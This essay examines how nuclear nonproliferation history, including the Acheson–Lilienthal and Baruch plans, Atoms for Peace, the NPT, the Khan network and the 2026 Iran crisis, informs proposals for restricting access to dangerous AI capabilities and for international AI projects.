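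Hendrycks and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. Three layers that each failed one time in ten would let through only one attempt in a thousand if their failures were independent. But they aren't independent, because a thief who gets the weights also escapes the company's filters and identity checks. Hendrycks and colleagues present nonproliferation as a way to gain time for making society more resilient, not as a permanent solution.

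### When restriction is worth its cost

All of these controls hinder people who mean no harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offered an early framework for deciding when that is justified. It describes misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Restricting the capability acts at the start of the chain. Patching vulnerable software or removing fake images limits the harm, and prosecution comes at the end.

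Societies mostly act late in the chain because by then they know more about what someone has done. When a user asks a model how best to hack a network, the developer can't easily tell whether that user is a criminal or a security tester hired by the network's owner.

Anderljung and Hazell express the choice as a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", which compares the value at stake on each side with how precisely a measure hits the misuse. In simplified form:

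*harm prevented / benefit lost = (total harm from misuse / total benefit from use) × (share of misuse stopped / share of legitimate use stopped)*

Suppose a model does $1 billion of good and $100 million of harm. A filter that stops 80 percent of the misuse and 2 percent of the legitimate use prevents $80 million of harm and costs $20 million, so its ratio is 0.1 × 40, or 4. A ban that stops the same share of misuse but half the legitimate use has a ratio of 0.16. Nobody knows the total harm from a rare catastrophe, so the formula is more useful for comparing two measures against the same threat than for deciding whether to act at all.

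They conclude that restricting a capability makes most sense when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and a restriction can mostly spare legitimate use. Nuclear weapons are their example of the first condition. Defense is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states would rather limit access. Spear phishing, which uses personalized messages to trick people into revealing sensitive information, is a harder case for restriction because the messages look much like ordinary marketing.

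Anderljung and Hazell's example of toxic chemicals shows that the best choke point can lie far from the AI model. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalizes toxic molecules. Within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Since the researchers had built the program from public software and data, neither chip controls nor guarding the model's weights would have stopped someone else from doing the same. Anderljung and Hazell still favor keeping such models on a company's servers to reduce the number of people who can use them. But they think controls outside AI, such as having chemical suppliers screen their orders, probably matter more.

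### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that people have compared AI to fifty or more things, and that the comparison to nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed. Critics think this comparison has misled policymakers about what they can control.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Their main objection is that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, which they say have no peaceful purpose. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist design a neurotoxin. They add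 that moving reactors and centrifuges across borders attracts attention, while a released model spreads freely. The AI industry is also scattered, and by their figures companies built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input as controllable as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have already moved advanced Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms could reduce the need for advanced chips. The commentary likens the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.

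It also argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old bomb transforms that state's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with performance. This difference matters for competition between states but less for misuse, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, questions whether the nuclear line was ever that clear. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line lay, which governments settled through political, legal and technical negotiation. The nuclear regime ended up with the tools that states would accept, rather than the most foolproof ones. The technical record supports her. France separates plutonium from spent fuel for its civil power program, and some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium.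 In 1946, an American committee had to draw up a list of dangerous activities because physics alone did not determine which ones belonged on it.

If people drew the nuclear line, they could also draw one for AI, for instance at the skills of an expert virologist. That line would be harder to enforce. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but the compute that went into a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Röhrlich's reply also doesn't address the objection about copying. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful model, and Sastry and colleagues make a similar point. This difference seems to me more serious because it concerns the finished product, and no agreement about chips would remove it.

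Time is another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that chips and nuclear material have a lot in common, including concentrated supply chains, but notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. AI is advancing too fast for that schedule. In their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

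Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an AI version of the IAEA, but most of these stress that the model fits AI poorly, because software changes quickly and leaves little for inspectors to see. Several works therefore focus on chips, borrowing the idea of controlling a physical input without assuming that the same inspection methods will work.

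Hatz identifies three uses of the nuclear comparison that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings about approaches that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Her sample probably favors this conclusion, because she included only works that drew on nuclear history for insights about AI and left out those that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Still, a warning can be useful because the two cases differ. The most radical precedent dates from the 1940s, when governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international organization.

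## Giving the dangerous work to one international body

That proposal came from the United States, which in 1946 was the only country with the bomb. In January, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and several people from industry. The Department of State published their plan as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

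The consultants recommended that one international body own and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, and that it be illegal for any country or company to do the same work.

### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

In a chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants rejected the alternative of letting every country develop atomic energy under a ban on bombs, with inspectors to check. A reactor built for heat or power can also produce plutonium, and they concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security against its diversion to bombs. A ban that relied only on good faith and policing would itself encourage secret evasion. Better inspectors would not solve this, because the problem came from rivalry between the countries developing atomic energy.

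The remedy required a list of dangerous work. The consultants' list, set out in a later chapter on Atomic Archive, included mining uranium and thorium, making plutonium in reactors, separating uranium-235 and studying atomic explosives. Countries could safely keep small research reactors, radioactive isotope production and, eventually, power stations that burned fuel unsuitable for bombs.

An Atomic Development Authority would take over the dangerous work. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and production plants, and lease fuel to countries whose reactor designs it had approved. An approved power reactor, for example, would have no place to insert fresh uranium and turn it into plutonium. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no country would gain a great advantage by seizing the plants on its soil.

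This arrangement would make cheating much easier to recognize. Suppose countries operate 200 lawful uranium mines and two of them secretly divert ore. Inspectors who catch 90 percent of diversions but wrongly suspect 5 percent of honest mines would accuse about twelve mines, of which only about two would be guilty. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called any unauthorized mine, reactor or separation plant a "red light". They also thought that a program large enough to be a threat would be impossible to hide, because it would have to cover every stage from the mine to the bomb.

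The consultants wanted the international authority to do research and build reactors as well as enforce rules. They argued that a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognize a new danger or a new way around the rules, and would struggle to attract good scientists. As an example, they noted that the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but that no law of nature required this. Enrichment plants did later become much smaller.

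They left some difficult questions open, such as how to compensate countries for their ore, which mines to open first and where to build the plants. They thought that practical answers could be found, and that the alternative to accepting some risk of evasion was to let countries arm themselves with atomic weapons.

### The correction on denaturing

The plan let countries run their own reactors partly because the authority would supply "denatured" fuel, which nobody could readily use in a bomb. Public discussion soon exaggerated how much protection this gave. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called together a group of its scientists, and on April 9 the Department of State released a clarification signed by twelve of the project's veterans, including Oppenheimer.

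Denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element to the explosive one. Reversing it takes a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, but smaller. The twelve estimated that building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or only some months if the plant already existed. Some denatured material would still work in a bomb, though much less effectively. They concluded that denaturing was useful but could not by itself remove the danger.

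Uranium-235 can be denatured by diluting it with enough uranium-238, which makes it useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again. Denaturing works much less well for plutonium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of this period for lessons about AI, states that denaturing is not technically possible, which is too strong for uranium.

The correction weakened the plan, whose list of safe activities depended on denatured fuel. A country with a power reactor and a hidden separation plant could have bombs in less than a year. The authority would therefore have to be confident that no such plant existed, which would require the kind of inspection the consultants had hoped to minimize.

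### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. By June he had changed it in ways that Zaidi and Dafoe describe as more hawkish and more favorable to business.

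Baruch shifted mining and refining to private industry, leaving the authority to own only what was potentially dangerous to world security and to license or inspect the rest. This probably weakened the warning sign of a violation, since a mine the authority did not own would no longer be illegal in itself.

Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. Acheson and other critics thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public that ending the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

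The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would give up little until later. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The earlier Acheson–Lilienthal report had also left the handover of American bombs until the end, and it gave no date for the United States to stop making them.

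Baruch spoke on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before controls. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs, so it alone would have had to disarm, before anyone had tested the controls.

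The formal Soviet position later shifted slightly. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, written by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses documents from Stalin's files to show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

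### Competing explanations of the failure

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945 he had launched a crash program to build a bomb, and Holloway thinks Stalin's diplomacy aimed to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly on the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his either.

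The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts some of the blame on Truman and Baruch, who would not compromise. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, American conventional forces were demobilizing rapidly while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe, so the administration refused to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years, and a joke in wartime Washington mocked the Russians' technical ability. Zaidi and Dafoe mention a harsher view, that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda and never expected the Soviet Union to accept it.

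Even two sincere governments would have had to agree on who moved first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States wanted working controls before it reduced its stockpile, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban before serious negotiations. Inspection also carried military risks, because a survey thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Talks could also have revealed how few bombs the Americans had. They still had fewer than 20 in 1947.

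Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough on its own. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the talks. They can imagine only unlikely alternatives, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two countries having equal forces. Equality may well have helped later. In a work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

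All of this evidence comes from one case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. It also covers only the attempt to get a monopoly adopted. Nobody ever tried to run one, so the consultants' claim that it would make cheating obvious remains untested.

### Three regimes for AI

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare this idea with two other agreements states might reach. They think professional norms and national standards are useful but too weak for a technology that could change the balance of power. They also think one state might get so far ahead that it dominates without any agreement.

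Emery-Xu and colleagues consider "NPT+", a regime modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most feasible. A few leading states keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and deny it to everyone else. In return, the other states get its benefits, perhaps by using AI models through servers they don't control. Leading states tend to like this arrangement because it preserves their lead, and tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than monitoring what a rival does at home. Emery-Xu and colleagues think some restriction of this kind will be necessary if AI makes possible cheap weapons that can't be defended against.

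But they doubt it would be enough unless the risks level off. Once both superpowers could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, more warheads gave them little advantage, so they could agree to limits. If instead every improvement in AI brings a further advantage, members of the club will keep taking risks to get ahead of one another.

Verified limits would bind the leading states too, for example by capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model. That would address dangers that arise while developers are building AI, which nonproliferation mostly doesn't address. But Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties since 1868 and find no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers did sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had nuclear weapons or allies that had them. The convention had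 no inspection system, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The United States accepted limits on missile defenses in 1972 and withdrew once the technology began to look workable. Caps might also keep many competitors just below the limit, where each could gain a lot by cheating.

Under a monopoly, inspectors would only need to check that nobody outside the international body had enough advanced chips for a large training run, rather than find out what each country's runs were for. The body would therefore control the chip supply, much as the 1946 authority would have controlled uranium. It might also deter competitors by being far ahead, if the cost of training keeps rising and each advance helps produce the next. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a possible advantage of an AI monopoly over a nuclear one, because nuclear technology had no strong tendency to keep the leader ahead.

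The paper identifies serious dangers in relying on a single international body. A state might capture the body and exclude others, the body might seize power itself, and poorer countries would hesitate to trust it. One safeguard would be to require cryptographic keys from several governments for large training runs. A cruder one would be to put the data centers where any major power could destroy them. The paper concludes that it is too soon to tell which of the three regimes is most suitable.

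### Proposals for a single project

More recent proposals mostly concern who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. They disagree most about which countries should take part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading Western companies, which would build large computing clusters and train the most advanced models. It dismisses a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. Such a partnership might reduce the number of Western companies with dangerous models, but it would leave the main rivalry in place, so by the reasoning of 1946 it would not be a monopoly.

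A national project would be easier to set up than an international one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct US government control. It draws on expert interviews to propose seven safety features, and warns that a careless or insecure project might harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a global project as one possible condition for ending a temporary agreement to limit AI development. The restrictions would still apply to everyone outside the project. This comes closest to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. It would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and the project could become very powerful compared with any single member.

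In January 2026 the research organization Forethought published a series on the subject. *An international project to develop AGI* sets out the arguments for and against such a project and includes a draft treaty in plain English. In another note in the series, Forethought argues that if AI begins to improve itself fast enough, the first AGI project could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies with explicitly temporary powers. The coalition would give other countries major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty.

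Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the note most relevant to misuse, points out that earlier proposals do not distinguish dangerous capabilities from helpful ones that a project should speed up. The 1946 consultants listed dangerous activities before deciding what the authority should own. A similar list for AI might let companies keep improving most models while the international body handled, say, advanced work on viruses. This division is difficult because a general-purpose model can acquire dangerous skills along with useful ones.

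Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that these plans face some of the same obstacles as international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about joint AI safety research, which might succeed even if the larger plans fail, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They don't make the same claim about misuse, and shared safety research would do little to stop criminals from misusing models they already have.

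### What a monopoly would do about cheap misuse

Under an AI monopoly, a large cluster of advanced chips in anyone else's hands would be the equivalent of an unauthorized uranium mine. Such a cluster is a clear warning only if it has no lawful use. That was easy to arrange for uranium mines in 1946 because hardly any civilian nuclear industry existed. AI already runs in private data centers around the world, and the chips that train a model can also run it for customers. Unless the international body took over all large data centers, inspectors would again have to decide whether a lawful operation was doing something unlawful, the task the consultants most wanted to avoid.

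A monopoly would do nothing about copies of models that are already outside its control. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede this in a footnote. They think even modest AI is likely to help rogue actors develop powerful biological weapons. If it does, staying ahead won't be enough for the monopoly, and some form of global verification will be needed. A government could make it a crime to possess certain model weights, but a downloaded model is easy to hide, whereas the 1946 plan relied on a bomb program being too big to hide.

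Timing therefore matters, because a monopoly that existed before a dangerous capability appeared could keep the first model with that capability from being published. Even then, the monopoly would not last indefinitely. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding that, in computer vision, better algorithms halve every six months the computing power needed to train a model. At that rate, the requirement would fall about a thousandfold in five years, and a cluster too small to attract attention could eventually train a dangerous model. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect that widely available hardware will be enough in the long run, even for superintelligence.

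A single project may reduce misuse most by giving thieves fewer targets. Suppose ten companies each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing the weights of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. For a single, equally secure project, it would be 2 percent. But a merged project would probably employ many of the same people, and spies who now divide their attention among ten companies would all concentrate on it.

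The project's staff and governors would also hold the capability that everyone else had given up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international body might lack the physical means to dominate the world, just as a scientific agency with nuclear material would have no bombers to deliver a warhead. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which a body with the best models and large data centers could launch without any other weapon. Requiring several governments' keys for each training run would not prevent an insider from misusing a model that the project had already trained.

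## Trading access for restraint

After the plan for international ownership failed, the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the government from sharing it even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. This did little to delay other countries. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and several smaller countries were already planning or running research reactors. American policy then moved toward a trade, in which other countries would get civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to make weapons with it and let inspectors check.

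### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

President Dwight Eisenhower announced the new policy, Atoms for Peace, at the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers deposit uranium and fissile material with an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electric power. The deposited material could not go into bombs. Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could spare two or three times as much as the Soviet Union, so the plan would also have protected the American lead.

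Governments preferred to choose their own customers, so hardly any material reached the bank, but the technology still spread. The United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, including a reactor in Tehran that started up in 1967. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the deal included no right to inspect it. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and described the test as peaceful.

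Scholars disagree about whether civilian aid usually has this effect. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2012 book *Atomic Assistance* found that countries receiving it were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced military threats. But Nicholas Miller's 2017 article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argued that a country with a civilian program is easier to watch and has more to lose from sanctions, because it depends on foreign fuel and parts. Both effects could be real, in which case the result depends on how much control the supplier keeps after delivery.

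The agency that Eisenhower proposed, the IAEA, opened in Vienna in 1957. Its statute requires it both to promote nuclear energy and to ensure that its help isn't used for military purposes. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. At first, inspectors could check only the reactors and materials that a government had agreed to place under safeguards. The 1946 consultants had rejected this kind of system, in which countries run their own nuclear programs under inspection, because they thought it would invite cheating.

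### Who gives what to whom

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made the trade nearly universal. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, puts the treaty's membership at 191.

| Party | Promises | Gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| The five states that tested a bomb before 1967 | Not to give anyone else nuclear weapons, and to negotiate toward disarmament | Fewer nuclear rivals, and no deadline for giving up their own weapons |
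| All other members | Never to acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material | Civilian nuclear technology, and some assurance about their neighbors |
| Members that export nuclear goods | To require safeguards on what they sell to states without nuclear weapons | Some protection from competitors who would sell without conditions |

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, though France and China joined the treaty only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

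The treaty's five nuclear powers have only partly kept their promise to negotiate disarmament "in good faith". Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. The total is now far lower, but none of the five has disarmed.

Two other provisions help a country that wants a bomb and is willing to wait. The treaty protects peaceful nuclear work, and governments have read this to include enriching uranium and separating plutonium. A member can therefore stay within the rules until it is, in Robichaud's phrase, "a screw's turn" from a bomb. Any member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give its reasons, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The exchange is lopsided because a country that has learned to enrich uranium keeps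 the skill after it leaves.

### Supplier controls and the Khan network

In its early years, Robichaud writes, the treaty was "more signal than barrier". India's test pushed the exporting countries to tighten their controls. In 1974 they issued a "trigger list" they had already been working on, of goods that a buyer could have only under safeguards. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then began meeting in London. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 1978 guidelines urged restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium plants even to buyers who accepted inspection. Treaty membership also grew, from 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

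The group works by consensus, and its guidelines are voluntary until a member writes them into its own law. In 2008 it exempted India from the rule that a buyer must have all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. India therefore got much of the access that treaty members get, without accepting the same restraint.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how much nuclear technology could get past the suppliers. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs and knowledge of which firms made the parts back to Pakistan, which used both to build its own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also supplied Libya with a bomb design.

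A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for the Libyan order, and a company in Dubai handled the shipping. Neither country belonged to the suppliers' group, and the Malaysian firm said it had not known what the parts were for. In October 2003, American and British intelligence tracked a shipment on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and officials had the ship diverted to Italy and searched. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later.

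Robichaud thinks the controls held up surprisingly well even against Khan. That seems right for Libya, which spent years buying equipment and never enriched a useful amount of uranium. It is too generous for Iran and North Korea, which had better engineers and built working centrifuges from what they bought. Export controls thus tended to delay buyers longer the less they could do for themselves. The controls also depended on physical shipments. Khan's customers needed thousands of precisely machined parts, which intelligence agencies could follow and seize, whereas someone selling a stolen AI model would only have to send a file.

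### Resolution 1540

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on February 4, 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. His network had exposed a legal gap, since the NPT restrains governments, Pakistan had never signed it, and many countries where his associates worked had no law against what they were doing.

Twelve weeks later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It binds every UN member, including those outside the NPT, and covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. States must not help any non-state actor get such weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid individuals and groups to make, acquire, possess, transport or use them, or to finance attempts to do so. They must also account for and guard the relevant materials, police their borders and control exports.

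Japan's experience with Aum Shinrikyo shows why the legal duty matters. Making sarin was not in itself a crime when the cult attacked Matsumoto in 1994, and parliament banned it only after the subway attack the following year. A law against possession or production lets the police act before anyone is hurt.

But the resolution leaves enforcement to each government. It requires "appropriate effective" measures without specifying them. The committee that oversees it collects national reports and offers help but sends no inspectors. No terrorist group has had a nuclear bomb, either before 2004 or since, so the record can't show how much the resolution has contributed.

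### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that named eight likely newcomers by 1973, as Robichaud recounts. Of those eight, China and Israel had the bomb by then, and India tested one a year later. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built one.

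The forecasters had assumed that technical difficulty was the main obstacle to building a bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build one had yet resisted doing so. But Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries now keep some ability to build one as a hedge. Most of them have chosen not to build one, and a scarcity of fissile material can't explain their restraint.

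The superpowers offered their allies protection on the condition that they stayed non-nuclear. South Korea, for example, was alarmed by cuts in American troops and tried to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. It dropped the purchase in early 1976 after Washington warned that the deal would put the whole alliance at risk. The guarantee and the threat to withdraw it worked together. Guarantees explain less about Sweden, which was formally neutral and still gave up its nuclear weapons program in the 1960s after a long domestic argument over cost and morality.

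Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments such as North Korea's. That record understates how well sanctions work, because it leaves out any government that gives up at the prospect of them. Force has also had mixed results. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its program, but Iraq started a large secret enrichment effort that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

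Robichaud suspects that norms may matter more than any of these. Most governments now see little military or political use in a nuclear bomb, and regional treaties make it easier for neighbors to trust one another's restraint. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have signed such a treaty, with Cuba the last to sign, in 1995. This explanation is hard to test because a government that feels safe has less reason to want a bomb, whether or not it respects the norm. Ukraine's experience shows that norms and promises may not keep a country safe. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for economic aid and security assurances, but Russia, which had given some of those assurances, later invaded.

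Scarcity probably matters most because it lets the other measures work. A bomb program takes years, costs a great deal and employs thousands of people, so allies have time to object and a new government has time to cancel it. If a leader could get a bomb within days, a threat of sanctions would often come too late.

These explanations also depend on the small number of decision makers. Nine of the 193 UN members, nearly 5 percent, have nuclear weapons. The world can live, precariously, with that failure rate because those nine have mostly wanted the bomb for deterrence, whereas the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would want to use it.

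### The treaty in 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on May 22 without an agreed statement, the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, said a very important reason was a paragraph in the draft that read, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under IAEA safeguards.

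Viet called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that these conferences should not focus on single regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them. Such disputes also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to break down. The failure had no legal effect, because the treaty's obligations don't depend on a closing statement. But by late November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the bargain.

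Iran is the more serious problem. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the damaged ones. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, but it has been unable to verify the stockpile since the bombing, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). At 60 percent, the stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's planning figure is 25 kilograms per bomb, so this would be enough for ten bombs, which matches the estimate by IAEA director Rafael Grossi.

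A wider war began on February 28, 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral since 2006, when the council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out that action is unlikely this time because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any penalty. Iran's president said his country would accept inspection as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

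Iran has meanwhile been debating whether to leave the treaty. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Around the same time, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, said that no decision had been made and that it would depend on Washington's behavior, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). He added that Iran still held to a religious decree against atomic weapons. On November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that oversees the supreme leader, called a review of withdrawal and military doctrine an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The supreme leader would have the final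 say. Parliament was debating both questions the next day, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

Iran's opponents can point out that it enriched uranium far beyond what power reactors use and failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Its defenders can answer that two nuclear-armed states bombed a treaty member, while North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked. If more governments come to believe that membership leaves them less protected, the offer of civilian technology won't be enough to keep them in the treaty. Withdrawal could also spread, since Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would develop a bomb if Iran did.

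### Offering access to AI models

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security has proposed a similar trade for AI, which he described in CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* Governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centers that train models and monitor who trains the most capable ones. Countries that accepted these controls would get easier access to capable models for peaceful purposes. A scientist could use a model for discovery, Scharre said, "just not to make biological weapons".

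A supplier keeps much more control over a model it runs on its own servers than over an exported reactor, at least as long as the weights stay secret. Canada could not take back its reactor after India's test, but an AI company can cut off a customer in seconds. A customer may still learn more than the supplier intended by training its own model on the answers, and Scharre concedes that a single leak would be enough to put the model beyond the supplier's control.

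Robichaud doubts that the incentives carry over to AI. He told CyberScoop that most countries value the IAEA for its practical help with everything from radiotherapy to nuclear power plants. Nuclear energy takes a lot of capital and expertise, so countries benefit from an agency that provides them. He sees no clear market failure that would keep the benefits of AI from spreading without such an agency.

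His objection looks stronger now that open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. If the gap is less than a year, as Bengio's expert group estimated, a country that refuses the trade gives up less than a year of progress. A government could make access more valuable by restricting it for everyone else, but the countries left out would then have more reason to support a rival supplier.

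Computing power would be a more tempting offer than model access, because data centers, like reactors, are expensive and need continuing supplies. But chips sent abroad as a reward can train a model the sender didn't approve. Sending them would repeat the mistake of Atoms for Peace unless the sender kept some control over their use.

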